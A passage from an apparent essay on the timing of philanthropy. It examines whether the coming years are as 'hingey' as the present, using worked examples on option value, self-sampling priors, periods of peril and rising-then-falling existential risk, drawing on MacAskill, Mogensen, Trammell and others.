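The most dangerous year can differ from the hingiest one because spending takes time to have an effect. Suppose a technology will arrive in year 10 and bring a 10% risk of catastrophe that year, compared with 0.1% in every other year. A safeguard takes six years to develop and install, and more money can't speed it up because each stage needs the results of the last. A unit of money spent on it by year 4 does 1 unit of good if it goes to the right problem. Later money can pay only for emergency measures worth 0.1 units. Donors have a 50% chance of choosing the right problem in year 0, and this rises by five percentage points a year as they learn.

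| Year | Risk in that year | Chance of choosing the right problem | Good done if the choice is right | Hingeyness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 60% | 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 70% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 75% | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 10% | 100% | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Hingeyness peaks in year 4 and falls by almost 90% a year later. In year 10, the risk is a hundred times as high as in year 4, but a unit of money does a seventh as much good. A donor who invests one unit at 5% a year and waits until year 10 has 1.63 units to give and does 0.16 units of good, compared with 0.85 if they had given in year 4.

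The drop is so sharp because everyone knows the date. If the technology is equally likely to arrive in any year from 7 to 13, hingeyness is 0.50 in year 0, then 0.55, 0.52 and 0.48 over the next three years, and falls gradually after that. The uncertainty moves the peak earlier, to year 1, because work that starts later may not finish in time. It also makes the first few years similarly hingey, even though the donor expects a catastrophe-sized risk within about a decade.

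Hingeyness can even fall while annual risk rises. On the path where a dangerous decade starts in three years, annual risk rises ninefold at that point. If useful work still takes six years, money spent now takes effect in year 6 and can help in seven of the ten dangerous years, while money spent when the danger begins can help in only four. If a unit of money lowers the risk equally in each year it reaches, hingeyness falls by 43% over those three years. So anyone inferring even the direction of a change in hingeyness from a forecast of risk also has to estimate how long the work takes, how much of it others will do, and whether the risk will fall afterwards.

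### What MacAskill's definition leaves open

MacAskill's definition does not fully settle which effects belong in $h_t$. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply to MacAskill's chapter, thinks the deepest problem is the line between direct spending and investment. MacAskill excludes investment from influentialness, and he counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment. But he also treats the chance to shape lasting values in 1600 as a possible source of influence, which would make shaping values direct spending. Mogensen asks why the line should run there, and on which side we should put money spent on recruiting altruists, or time spent on making existing altruists more powerful. Defining investment as anything done for a distant benefit would not solve this, because longtermists do almost everything for distant benefits, and nearly all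 their spending would then be investment.

This makes a large difference to Ord's advice. In the earlier example, building a field was worth 10 at the start and research was worth 1. The first year is as hingey as the twentieth if building a field counts as direct spending, but only a tenth as hingey if it counts as investment.

Mogensen also asks whose beliefs determine the "expected" good. MacAskill says that we should use our own probabilities, yet he argues that people in 1600 had little influence because they knew so little. Their ignorance may have stopped them from choosing the action that is best by our probabilities, but they could still have taken it. Mogensen considers a revised definition, which takes what people would have chosen, given their own beliefs, if they had tried to do the most good, and values that choice by our probabilities. Suppose a donor in 1600 could have funded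 either a project worth 10 by our probabilities or one worth 1, and would have picked the second. The most good the donor *could* have done is 10, but the revised definition gives 1.

MacAskill seems to need the repair. His earlier definition, in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, was already close to it, because it depended on which longtermist we would rather give the money to, and that person would then choose how to spend it. If we instead use the good that donors *could* do, learning no longer affects hingeyness, and MacAskill's notion becomes much like Hoeijmakers's.

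Calling one time more influential than another is also ambiguous. It could mean that direct spending does more good at that time, or that direct spending beats investing by more. Suppose that a unit spent directly did 5 units of good ten years ago and does 10 now, and that in each case investing the unit does as much good as spending it. Direct spending has become twice as good, but this gives a donor no reason to wait, since investing is no better than spending today. Mogensen thinks that MacAskill relies on the first reading, but that a donor choosing between spending and investing needs the second.

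His remaining complaint is that MacAskill's version of the hinge hypothesis doesn't match Parfit's. On MacAskill's version, we are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people who will ever live. If we knew this, we would know that humanity survives, and preventing extinction this century would not be urgent. In the formula, $\Delta_t$ would be zero for extinction risk. But Parfit thought of the hinge as a dangerous period in which survival is uncertain, so preventing extinction is especially urgent.

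Mogensen suggests claiming instead that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. A 1% chance of 10,000 trillion people gives an expected 100 trillion, so someone can accept this claim and still think humanity will probably die out soon. The change undermines one of MacAskill's arguments against the hypothesis, but it matters little for the similarity assumption, which doesn't require comparing ourselves with everyone who will ever live.

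### Counting learning and crowding separately

The similarity assumption is easier to defend if hingeyness covers only the opportunities that exist, as it does for Hoeijmakers. In the example with the known date, a unit of money spent on the right problem does the same good in every year up to year 4, so his version of the assumption holds for those years. Hingeyness in MacAskill's sense rises by 40% over the same period because donors learn. With the uncertain date, it is almost the same after three years as at the start, but only because a 30% gain from learning happens to offset a 26% loss from the growing chance of missing the deadline.

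Once crowding by other donors is included, the value of giving stays level only by another coincidence. Suppose the opportunities themselves stay the same for three years and learning makes a gift 30% more valuable. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar keeps its value if funding from like-minded donors grows by about 9% a year, but loses half of it if that funding grows by 37% a year. Hoeijmakers can defend his assumption without knowing the actual growth rate, but he needs it later to decide when to give.

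MacAskill's notion includes only part of this crowding. Trammell's model has a separate curve for diminishing returns. If $x_t$ stands for everyone's spending, the effect of other donors is part of that curve, but if it stands for one donor's spending, the effect is part of hingeyness. MacAskill told commenters that hingeyness falls as more people spend money on long-term influence, which fits the second reading.

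These factors need to be separated carefully because one observation can involve several of them. Ord's estimate that early research may be worth less than a tenth as much as later research combines the chance of choosing the wrong problem, which is a matter of learning, with the chance that others would have done the work anyway, which is closer to crowding. It also includes the better tools that people will build in the meantime, which change the opportunities. A donor who uses the whole factor of ten as a learning rate and then adjusts for crowding counts some of the crowding twice.

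Even with separate counting, the assumption also fails when there is a deadline like the one in year 4, because the deadline limits what a donor can achieve even if they know exactly what to fund and have no competition.

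## Being similar in expectation and being similar in fact

In the example of the six-year safeguard, hingeyness fell by almost 90% in one year when everyone knew when the technology would arrive. Uncertainty about the date made the forecast fall much more gradually, but the deadline itself was just as abrupt.

A year's actual hingeyness is the value it turns out to have, whereas the similarity assumption is only about expected hingeyness.

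### One decisive year in fifty

Suppose that exactly one of the next 50 years is decisive and that each is equally likely to be the one. A unit of money does 100 units of good in the decisive year and 1 in any other. Every year then has the same expected hingeyness:

$$\tfrac{1}{50}\times 100+\tfrac{49}{50}\times 1=2.98.$$

The similarity assumption is exactly true here for all 50 years, although one of them is a hundred times as hingey as its neighbours. I think this is Hoeijmakers's best defence. He never claimed that the years would turn out alike, so he isn't refuted by the fact that the course of history sometimes depends on a single summer, as it may have in Philadelphia in 1787. A critic has to say which of the coming years is more likely than this one to contain such a summer.

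Ignoring investment returns, equal averages imply that giving now is as good as giving on any later date the donor picks today, but not that it is as good as waiting to see what happens. In the same example, a donor who spends now expects to do 2.98 units of good. A donor who holds the money and is sure to recognise the decisive year does 100, and one who recognises it half the time, and otherwise spends in an ordinary year, does 50.5 on average. If waiting has no other drawback, it is better whenever the chance of recognising the year is above 2%, which is the chance of picking that year blindly.

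This advantage is called option value. Founders Pledge explains that a donor who invests usually gives up only the option of giving now, while a donor who gives now gives up all the other options. Franklin's bequest had little option value because he fixed the date himself.

Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to...*, discussed this with Trammell on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin noticed that the hinges people find in the past are mostly short periods in particular places, whereas people who call our own time a hinge usually mean the whole century. If they mean that some single year will matter, perhaps 2057, a donor should be saving for it. Trammell agreed, and he thinks the case for spending a lot now requires this year, or the next ten or so, to be far more influential than later ones.

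The table adds investment returns and losses to the example. A donor who misses the decisive year spends the money after year 50. Losses are the yearly chance that the money disappears or goes to something worthless, for instance because of a war or a change in the donor's values.

| | Gives now | Always recognises the year | Recognises it half the time | Always recognises it a year late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
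| No returns or losses | 2.98 | 100 | 50.5 | 1 |
| 5% returns | 2.98 | 419 | 215 | 4.4 |
| 5% returns, 3% losses | 2.98 | 162 | 82 | 1.7 |
| 5% returns, 10% losses | 2.98 | 34 | 17 | 0.3 |

Even with a 10% chance of loss each year, a donor who recognises the decisive year half the time does almost six times as much good as one who gives now. But recognising it a year late helps very little. The 4.4 in the second row comes entirely from interest, and a donor who drew a date at random and kept to it would expect 12.5 with the same returns. The random date does better because it has a 2% chance of being right, whereas someone who always reacts a year late is certain to spend in an ordinary year.

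A good warning would therefore be extremely valuable. On the standard analysis, which MacAskill uses, a donor should be willing to pay for information up to the amount it adds to the expected result. If the saved money earned no returns and suffered no losses, a donor could spend 94% of it on a warning system that works half the time, and the remaining 6% would do as much good as the whole sum spent now. So a donor who accepts the similarity assumption and wants to wait may still have a good reason to spend some money today on finding out when to spend the rest.

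### How the forecast changes as the years pass

If ten years go by without the decisive one, 40 candidates remain, and the expected hingeyness of the next year rises to

$$\tfrac{1}{40}\times 100+\tfrac{39}{40}\times 1\approx 3.5.$$

After 40 uneventful years it is 10.9, and if the donor is still waiting in year 50, it is 100.

This is consistent with the 2.98 that the donor assigned to year 11 at the start. At that point there was a 20% chance that the decisive year would be over by year 11, which would make year 11 ordinary, and an 80% chance that it would still be to come. The average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3.475 = 2.98. In general,

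$$E_0[h_{11}]=E_0\big[E_{10}[h_{11}]\big],$$

where $E_0$ is an expectation formed today and $E_{10}$ is one formed after ten years. Today's forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts we might hold later, but it needn't equal any one of them. In this example the donor can be certain that the forecast for year 11 will change, because by then it will be either 1 or about 3.5.

The forecast rises after uneventful years only because the donor is sure that one of the 50 must be decisive. Other donors could also give this year a 2% chance and react differently to ten quiet years. One might think the chance is 2% every year until the decisive year comes. Another might apply Laplace's rule after 48 uneventful years, which gives 1/50 now and 1/60 after ten more. If there can be only one decisive year, their forecasts are:

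| Belief about the decisive year | This year | Year 11, as forecast today | Year 11, as forecast after ten uneventful years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the next 50, equally likely | 2.98 | 2.98 | 3.48 |
| 2% chance every year until it comes | 2.98 | 2.62 | 2.98 |
| Laplace's rule after 48 uneventful years | 2.98 | 2.37 | 2.65 |

In the second row the annual chance never changes, but today's forecast for year 11 is 12% lower than the one for this year, because there is an 18% chance that the decisive year will already have passed. "The next few years will be like this one" could therefore mean that today's forecast is the same for each of those years, or that the annual forecast will stay the same until the decisive year comes. If the decisive year comes only once, these can't both be exactly true. Hoeijmakers didn't need to choose between them for a period of two or three years, since even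 with a 2% annual chance the gap after three years is only 4%.

A more serious problem is that we can observe the present year but can't yet observe the next one. If the donor who recognises the decisive year half the time sees no sign that this year is decisive, the chance that it is falls from 2% to about 1%, and its expected hingeyness falls from 2.98 to 2.0. Next year's expected hingeyness is 3.0, which is 50% higher. For a donor who never misses the signs, this year's figure is 1 and next year's is still about 3. So the better donors are at recognising decisive years, the less they should accept the similarity assumption in a quiet year. The assumption fits best for a donor who can learn nothing about a year by living in it, and that donor has no option value to gain by waiting.

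### Watching and then pouncing

In *When should an effective altruist donate?* (2019), MacAskill calls the strategy "watch then pounce". The donor invests and watches for an unusually cost-effective opportunity. When one appears, the donor gives it all the money it can use.

In his model the best opportunity today is worth 1. Each year there is a 10% chance of a new opportunity worth 2, and if none appears, the best existing one loses 20% of its value. The chance that a new opportunity appears within seven years is 52%, so a donor who waits for it can expect 0.52 × 2 = 1.04, slightly more than the 1 from giving immediately.

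MacAskill assigns no value to the other 48% of cases. If the donor then gives to the best opportunity left, which is worth 0.21, the total is 1.14, and a five-year wait is already enough to beat giving now. A donor who committed in advance to giving in year 7 would do much worse, averaging 0.39 if each new opportunity closes within a year and the old ones keep losing value. So it can be right to wait even when expected hingeyness is falling fast, and the case for waiting doesn't depend on the similarity assumption.

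How long a donor should be willing to wait depends on how much better the rare opportunity is. In MacAskill's model, a donor should give now if returns and the chance of loss together shrink the fund by more than about 9% a year. In the 50-year example, where the rare year is a hundred times as good, a donor who recognises it half the time could lose about a third of the fund every year and still do as well by waiting as by giving now.

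Only a limited amount of money benefits from this strategy. If the first $10 million spent in the decisive year does 100 units of good per dollar and any further money does 1, an eleventh million gains nothing by waiting for that year. Founders Pledge thinks that a fund of limited size could achieve most of the strategy's value. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that he would want at least one lobbyist for the very long term at a constitutional convention after a third world war, but that a second would matter less. A donor who expects others to wait for the same moment should therefore expect to gain less by waiting.

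The strategy also needs a signal that comes early enough. Some opportunities are visible long before much money can be spent on them. MacAskill's example is gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, which might make it possible to eradicate malaria fairly cheaply. Researchers would first have to test whether this is feasible and safe, and a donor could follow the results. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came with far less warning, and Trammell doubts that people at the time knew how dangerous it was.

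More money would probably not have helped in 1962. As Trammell says, the outcome depended on the American president and other world leaders, and nobody could buy their decisions. Even where money helps, it has to reach the right people quickly. A donor-advised fund, an account that holds money already committed to charity, stops donors from later spending that money on themselves. But it can pay only registered charities, so it would be little use if the best response were to finance a company or a political campaign.

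Finally, the donor and the money have to survive until the moment comes. MacAskill treats the yearly chance that a catastrophe makes savings worthless as a mild reason to give now, and cites the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction. The reason seems stronger for a donor who is waiting for a crisis, because the money is most likely to be lost in the year it is meant for. In the 50-year example, a 50% chance of losing everything in the decisive year adds only one percentage point to the average annual risk of loss but halves the value of waiting.

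Trammell has a partial answer. If everyone knows there is a 1% annual risk of existential catastrophe, lenders will demand about one percentage point more in interest, which compensates investors for the risk of waiting. This works only for dangers lenders have noticed, so a donor who hopes to spot a decisive year before other people do can't expect interest rates to reflect it already.

The COVID-19 pandemic was an early test of when patient donors should spend. Wiblin and colleagues had interviewed Trammell before it began, and they followed up with him about it before publishing the interview in March 2020. He thought that patient donors should probably keep waiting despite the pandemic's severity, because most of the damage would come within a few years, and governments and less patient donors were already willing to pay for whatever money could achieve. He would wait for a crisis with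 unusually lasting effects, or until the fund was large enough to pay for more substantial preparation against the next pandemic.

### Whether anyone would notice in time

People may recognise a decisive period only afterwards. Trammell mentions the Council of Jerusalem, where early Christian leaders decided whether converts had to be circumcised. That decision has affected billions of people, but a philanthropist at the time would have seen a dispute within a small religious movement. John Adams, however, foresaw that the American constitution would shape institutions for a very long time. Lasting influence may be easier to foresee at a constitutional convention, where everyone present knows they are making lasting rules, than in a new religion.

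Convergence Analysis pairs Greg Lewis's doubt that our descendants will recognise hinges with a similar argument about AGI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on risks from advanced AI. Yudkowsky expected that after each breakthrough people would still struggle to guess how many more were needed, so they would remain about equally uncertain "until very near the end". If he is right, a donor waiting for a clear sign of AGI will probably get it too late. The argument is weaker for other decisive events, such as a war or a new constitution, which people can often see coming.

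People watching for hinges can also see ones that aren't there. Convergence Analysis quotes MacAskill's reasons for expecting this: current events are more vivid than distant ones, past or future; people who want more work on extinction risk have a motive to find the risk high; and earlier generations exaggerated the dangers of trains, bicycles and horse manure. Trammell has the impression, though he says he has no data, that most people before about 1500 thought, correctly, that they lived in a stagnant or cyclical world that nobody could change. If so, false alarms may be mainly a problem of the last few centuries, when there have also been more real causes for alarm.

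Watching for the decisive year is less valuable when some alarms are false, but still worthwhile. Suppose that in the 50-year example an alarm always sounds in the decisive year, but also sounds in 5% of ordinary years. A donor who spends at the first alarm has a 37% chance of spending in the decisive year and can expect to do about 38 units of good, compared with 100 if there were no false alarms. If an alarm sounds in the first year, the chance that it is the decisive year rises from 2% to 29%. Spending then does 29.7 units of good on average, while waiting for the next alarm does 27.4, so the donor should spend even though the alarm is probably false. This supports Lewis's advice to act on partial evidence, unless the same evidence makes the following years look just as important, as MacAskill thought it usually would.

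Preparation is a harder problem for a donor who watches for signs of a decisive year. When useful work takes years, as the six-year safeguard did, a warning in the decisive year itself comes too late, however reliable it is. The donor needs the warning six years earlier, when there may be no signs to notice.

A donor can prepare for the decisive year without knowing when it will come, for example by paying now to train people or set up an institution that will be ready whenever it does. If a unit spent this way does 20 units of good in that year, spending now beats waiting unless the donor has more than a 19% chance of both recognising the year in time and being able to use the money. The value of such preparation falls slowly, because the decisive year is more likely to be over as time passes. Today's forecast for the same spending three years from now is 18.9 units, only 6% less than this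 year's 20. If the most valuable things to fund must be in place before anyone knows when they will matter, a donor can accept that the next few years are about as hingey as this one and, ignoring investment returns, still do best by giving now.

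## Views on which influence changes slowly

If the present is not special, next year probably isn't either, and a donor should expect the two to be about equally hingey. Someone who thinks humanity faces centuries of danger, or who expects the danger to grow for decades before it recedes, can reach almost the same conclusion. These people disagree about how much good a donor can do today, but the similarity assumption depends only on how much expected hingeyness changes from one year to the next.

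### The low chance of being among the most influential

MacAskill argues against the hinge of history hypothesis from the number of people still to come. He relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption, the principle that you should reason as if you were a random member of the group you belong to. Before you look at any evidence, your chance of being among the top $m$ of $n$ people in any respect is then $m/n$. For example, someone in Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among its hundred funniest people. If humanity settles 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people may be still to come, and our chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Even with only 100 trillion people to come, the chance is one in 100 million.

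Evidence can sometimes easily overcome a very low prior (the probability we start from). Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in $10^{68}$, yet we believe it when we see it. But if the cards came out in perfect order, we would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks we should be just as suspicious when we conclude that we are among the most influential people ever, because people easily overrate their own times. He quotes Li Si, a Qin dynasty philosopher, who urged his ruler to unify the world because "This is the one moment in ten thousand ages".

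To raise the probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, we would need evidence about ten million times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. For a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance, that ratio is about 3. The arguments for a time of perils or a lock-in of values are informal and mostly about the future, so MacAskill doubts that their ratio is close to ten million.

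Applying the same principle to years instead of people gives neighbouring years the equal chances discussed earlier, so the slope is zero unless evidence about particular years overrides those chances.

The reasoning that makes it almost incredible that we live at *the* hinge of history still allows us to believe, on much less evidence, that one year in the near future is hingier than another. Greg Lewis objected in a comment on MacAskill's 2019 post that a donor needs to compare the present only with times to which they can pass resources. MacAskill accepts this and suggests a horizon of perhaps a thousand years, which still leaves billions of people to compare ourselves with. But Hoeijmakers's donor is deciding about the next few years and can reconsider afterwards. The prior chance that this year is the hingiest of the next ten is 1 in 10, and evidence that favours the claim by a factor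 of 10 would raise that to 53%.

The prior also concerns only the ranking of years, and some year must rank first even if they hardly differ. One commenter on the 2019 post asked whether the most influential time would stand out by a large factor or only by something like 1.5. If the factor is 1.5, a donor who picked the worst year instead of the best would lose no more than a third of the value. If one year is a thousand times as hingey as the others, two neighbouring years could differ enormously even though each had the same chance of ranking first. The equal chances would only mean that a donor couldn't predict which of the two would be better.

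### Uncertainty about how many people will live

MacAskill gets this tiny prior by assuming that the vast future will happen. Mogensen's alternative version of the hypothesis, in which only the expected number of future people is astronomical, leads to a different calculation. If $N$ is the number of people to come, in millions, the Self-Sampling Assumption gives us a chance of

$$E(1/N), \quad \text{not} \quad 1/E(N),$$

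of being among the million most influential people from now on.

Dividing one by civilisation's expected length can greatly understate the chance that this century is the most influential. Suppose civilisation has an even chance of lasting 10 centuries or a million. Its expected length is about 500,000 centuries, which might suggest a chance of 1 in 500,000. But if civilisation lasts only 10 centuries, the chance is 1 in 10, and that case alone contributes 5%. In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. That alone gives us a chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of being among the million most influential people, over ten trillion times the figure MacAskill calculated for a galactic future.

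William Kiely had made a similar point in the comments on MacAskill's 2019 post. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction per century and found a 4.65% chance that the present century is the most influential of those remaining. With the same risk spread evenly over the years, this year has a 0.0925% chance of being the most influential remaining year, and next year has a 0.0825% chance, 11% lower.

The seemingly large drop from this year to the next comes entirely from the cases in which humanity dies out this year, which make this year the most influential remaining year by default. Whenever there is a next year, it is as likely as this one to be the most influential, and the risk that there isn't one is already counted as a risk of losing the money. So Mogensen's correction greatly raises the probability that we live at the hinge of history, but barely affects the similarity assumption.

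A critic on the EA Forum attacked the original version of the argument from another direction. In 2019 MacAskill had used a 0.01% chance that civilisation lasts a trillion years, or $10^{10}$ centuries. If $x$ is the risk of extinction in a typical century, then

$$(1-x)^{10^{10}} = 0.0001, \qquad x \approx 0.00000009\%.$$

If our century is typical, as the argument seemed to require, its extinction risk must be about that small. MacAskill had elsewhere put the risk for the next century at less than 1%, which is consistent with this number but gives little support for it.

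The critic thought we should infer how long humanity will last from today's risk, not the reverse, because we know more about today's risk. If nuclear war alone poses a 0.1% risk per century, and later centuries are no safer, humanity has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand centuries and practically no chance of surviving a trillion years. MacAskill replied that he had stated the argument badly. He meant that *if* humanity has a vast future, we are unlikely to be among its most influential people, which implies nothing about the risk this century. The critic agreed that this version avoids the absurd number. The slope is the same whoever is right, because a constant risk makes next year like this year whether it is 0.00000009% or 0.1% per century, although the lower risk leaves almost nothing for a donor to prevent.

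### Whether being early makes us influential

The same critic argued that, if the future is vast, the real surprise is how early we live. A commenter worked through an example in which $10^{100}$ people will ever live. A random person has a 1 in $10^{89}$ chance of being among the earliest 100 billion and a 1 in $10^{90}$ chance of being among the most influential 10 billion. Anyone who believes in such a future, and doesn't think we live in a simulation, already has to accept that we are among the earliest, however unlikely that is. If half of the most influential people live that early, someone among the earliest 100 billion has a 5% chance of being one of them.

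The disagreement is about how strongly influence is concentrated among early people. Earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse, and a lock-in would leave later people less to decide. But knowledge accumulates, which favours later people. MacAskill agreed that our early position calls for an enormous update and that, under a mixture of plausible assumptions, it is no longer very unlikely that early people are the most influential. He still thought Ord's rule, which divides the probability equally among ever longer periods, went too far.

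MacAskill also objected that the rule gives odd results in other cases. It would give the first person a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if that person expected billions of successors. And if there were only ever three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three quarters, although one of them has to be. Ord answered that he would use the rule only where the number of future people is very uncertain or where an early event rules out later ones, as extinction does. But he accepted that the rule fits the past badly. It gives humanity only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting through its first 2,000 centuries without a decisive event.

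Another commenter preferred to average over many simple ways influence might vary over time. He started with a 1% chance that the most influential moment falls within the next ten centuries. Giving more weight to early times, because causes come before effects, raised this only to 2%, since most of the added probability went to times before ours.

In 2025 the mathematician Olle Häggström argued that our evidence may be strong enough to overcome even a tiny prior that we live at the hinge of history. Humanity first ventures into space and first develops advanced AI only once, and these events seem likely to fall near the hinge, if there is one. A random person from a vast future would almost certainly not live within a century of them, but we do. That is so improbable that it can cancel much of the low prior. Häggström also warned that nobody has settled how to reason about one's own place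 in history, so a very small probability derived from such reasoning should not carry too much weight.

The answer seems convincing for the century as a whole, but most of the evidence for it applies equally to neighbouring years. People first went into space in 1961, which is almost as close to 2029 as it is to 2026. Only the evidence about advanced AI could distinguish these years, and only for someone with a view about when it will arrive.

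### Knowledge that keeps growing

MacAskill argues that people have become more influential over time, mainly because they have learned more, and that by induction we should expect this to continue. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw could produce mice. The same person probably regarded slavery as natural and torture as acceptable. We would rather this person had saved their money for us than spent it on improving the world as they saw it.

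The comparison with 1970 is closer, but MacAskill thinks we are still better placed to influence the future than people were then. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers hardly studied the ethics of creating future people before Parfit's 1984 book. He finds the same trend in charity for people alive at the time. In the 1920s nobody could buy cheap lifesaving medicines for the world's poorest people, because those medicines did not exist.

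We don't yet know how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, or how likely civilisation would be to recover from a smaller one. Philosophers also don't yet have a good theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value. MacAskill therefore expects later donors to do more good with the same money.

He gives no rate, and the slope depends heavily on how much influence has grown. If it grew steadily from 1970 to 2020 and continues at the same rate, the change over the next few years would be:

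| Total rise from 1970 to 2020 | Rise per year | Rise over 3 years | Rise over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.4% | 4% | 15% |
| Tenfold | 4.7% | 15% | 58% |
| Hundredfold | 9.6% | 32% | 151% |

If we again call two years similar when their influence differs by less than 10%, only the twofold rise keeps years similar over three years, and none of the rises does over ten. The inductive argument therefore fits the similarity assumption only roughly. It supports the view that the present is not the peak by implying that the near future will be somewhat more influential than the present.

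Hoeijmakers's definition of hingeyness leaves out the donor's learning, so most of this rise would count as a separate reason to wait, not as a rise in hingeyness.

The steady rates in the table may also be misleading, because the evidence comes from a few widely separated dates. Influence may have risen between the agricultural age and the industrial age without being any higher in the year 700 than in the year 600. If it rises in jumps, with a 1% chance of a tenfold jump each year, next year's expected hingeyness is 9% higher than this year's (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09), even though there is a 99% chance that next year will be just as hingey as this one.

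Mogensen doubts that the record shows a trend. MacAskill mostly compares the past with the present, and says little about whether people in 1920 were more influential than people in 1600. MacAskill's own method also gives a low prior to the conclusion that we are more influential than everyone before us. At least 100 billion people have lived, so our chance of being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. Someone who uses the Self-Sampling Assumption to reject one claim that we are unusually influential should hesitate before relying on another.

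Mogensen also finds it strange that influence should rise at all, since people in the past could affect everything that came later, including what we know and value. The claim that it rises makes sense only because MacAskill doesn't count what they achieved by investing. If a scholar in 1600 helped to found modern science, and modern science lets us detect asteroids, then the scholar produced part of our influence.

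Even the direction of the trend over recent decades is in dispute. Shulman thinks an extra altruist could quite plausibly have done more to reduce existential risk in 1960 than today, because almost nobody was working on it then. MacAskill had written that people a few decades ago could not have known about risks from AI or engineered pathogens. Shulman pointed out that Alan Turing and other computing pioneers had discussed the dangers of intelligent machines, and that scientists had feared germ warfare since the early twentieth century. MacAskill conceded that his claim was at least too strong. If Shulman is right, crowding has outweighed the growth of knowledge since 1960, and a donor's influence has fallen, at least on definitions of influence that include crowding.

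A rising trend must also end. The EA Forum critic agreed that hingeyness is probably still rising, but noted that it can't keep rising if the growth comes from existential risk, because humanity would not survive for long. MacAskill expects learning to slow down as well, and thinks it may already have slowed over the last 50 years. Neither point establishes when the rise will stop. A donor who extends the trend for three years assumes that it won't turn before then, which seems fairly safe for knowledge but less so for risk.

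### A dangerous period that lasts for centuries

Parfit thought the present was special and expected it to stay so for a long time. In a 2015 talk in Oxford, which MacAskill quotes, he argued that we may be the only intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, only we could found a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and we could also destroy that possibility. He expected the danger to shrink once people had settled other planets, where an asteroid hitting Earth could not kill them.

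The astronomer Carl Sagan named this kind of period the time of perils in 1994. He imagined that many civilisations discover how to destroy themselves before they learn to control that power, and that only some survive. Ord calls our own such period the precipice and expects it to last a few centuries at most. According to Mogensen's summary of Ord's case, it began with nuclear weapons because they made human-made threats to our survival greater than natural ones for the first time.

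Suppose a special period lasts $L$ years, and we are equally likely to be anywhere in it. The chance that it ends within the next $k$ years is then

$$\frac{k}{L} \qquad (k \le L).$$

For five years out of a century, this is 5%. For five years out of a decade, it is 50%. If hingeyness falls to a tenth of its former level when the period ends, we can also calculate how much it falls in expectation:

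| Length of the period | Chance it ends within 3 years | Chance it ends within 5 years | Expected fall in hingeyness over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30% | 50% | 45% |
| 100 years | 3% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 300 years | 1% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 years | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.045% |

For Parfit and Ord, the similarity assumption holds well over a few years, provided hingeyness stays level within the period. The fall is slightly smaller for a donor who counts catastrophes separately.

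The last row corresponds to MacAskill's favourite argument that the present is unusual. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. Even at 2% a year, in 10,000 years every atom in the galaxy would have to support $10^{19}$ times today's entire world output, so growth must slow long before then. If fast growth means that humanity discovers dangerous technologies unusually quickly, the most influential time may well fall in the period of fast growth. But a period of thousands of years gives a donor no reason to prefer this year to the next, or even this century to the next.

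Humanity may also remain mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, according to MacAskill. Even if people spread through the solar system, they could communicate easily, since light takes about an hour to cross the asteroid belt. He also doubts that living on other planets would protect us from the largest risks. Ord attributes almost two thirds of this century's existential risk to superintelligent AI with the wrong goals, and such a system could probably reach a second planet.

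A donor who is unsure how long the period lasts can't just use the most likely length. Suppose it has a 90% chance of lasting 300 years and a 10% chance of lasting only ten. The chance that it ends within five years is then 6.5%, and more than three quarters of that comes from the ten-year case. Again, a view the donor thinks is probably false can determine most of the slope.

Our position in the period may not be random either. We may know when it began. If the time of perils started with the atomic bomb in 1945 and will last exactly a century, it can't end before 2045, so the chance that it ends within five years of 2026 is zero instead of 5%. Without a known length, we could use a rule from the physicist Richard Gott and assume that we are equally likely to be at any fraction of the whole. If $a$ years have passed, the chance that the period ends within the next $k$ is

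$$\frac{k}{a+k}.$$

With 81 years behind us, this gives 5.8% for the next five.

When people start asking whether they live in a special time may also be evidence of how soon that time will end. Suppose that people in a dangerous century take the danger seriously only during the last 20 years, when its causes have become visible. Anyone who worries about it is then in those last 20 years, and the chance that the period ends within five is 25%. But people could equally start worrying early. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in 1955 that nuclear war might end the human race, and the danger remains decades after both men died. A donor would need some idea of what will end the period, such as a treaty or a new technology, to know whether to raise or lower the 5%.

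### Risk that rises and then falls

The calculation with $k/L$ assumes that influence stays constant throughout the special period and then drops suddenly. Economic models of existential risk suggest that it rises and falls gradually. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell describe a society in which technology makes people richer but can also create a risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. The society can give up some consumption to make itself safer.

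While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly and give up little of it for safety, so risk rises as technology improves. As they become richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and the future they could lose becomes more valuable, so they spend more on safety. Under fairly broad conditions, the risk eventually falls. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. They also argue that faster technological progress can raise the annual risk in the short run but lower the overall chance of a catastrophe, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage.

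The shape alone tells us neither when the peak comes nor how steep the sides are, and a donor needs both. As an illustration, let the annual risk follow a bell curve

$$r(t) = r_{\max}\, e^{-(t-p)^2/(2w^2)},$$

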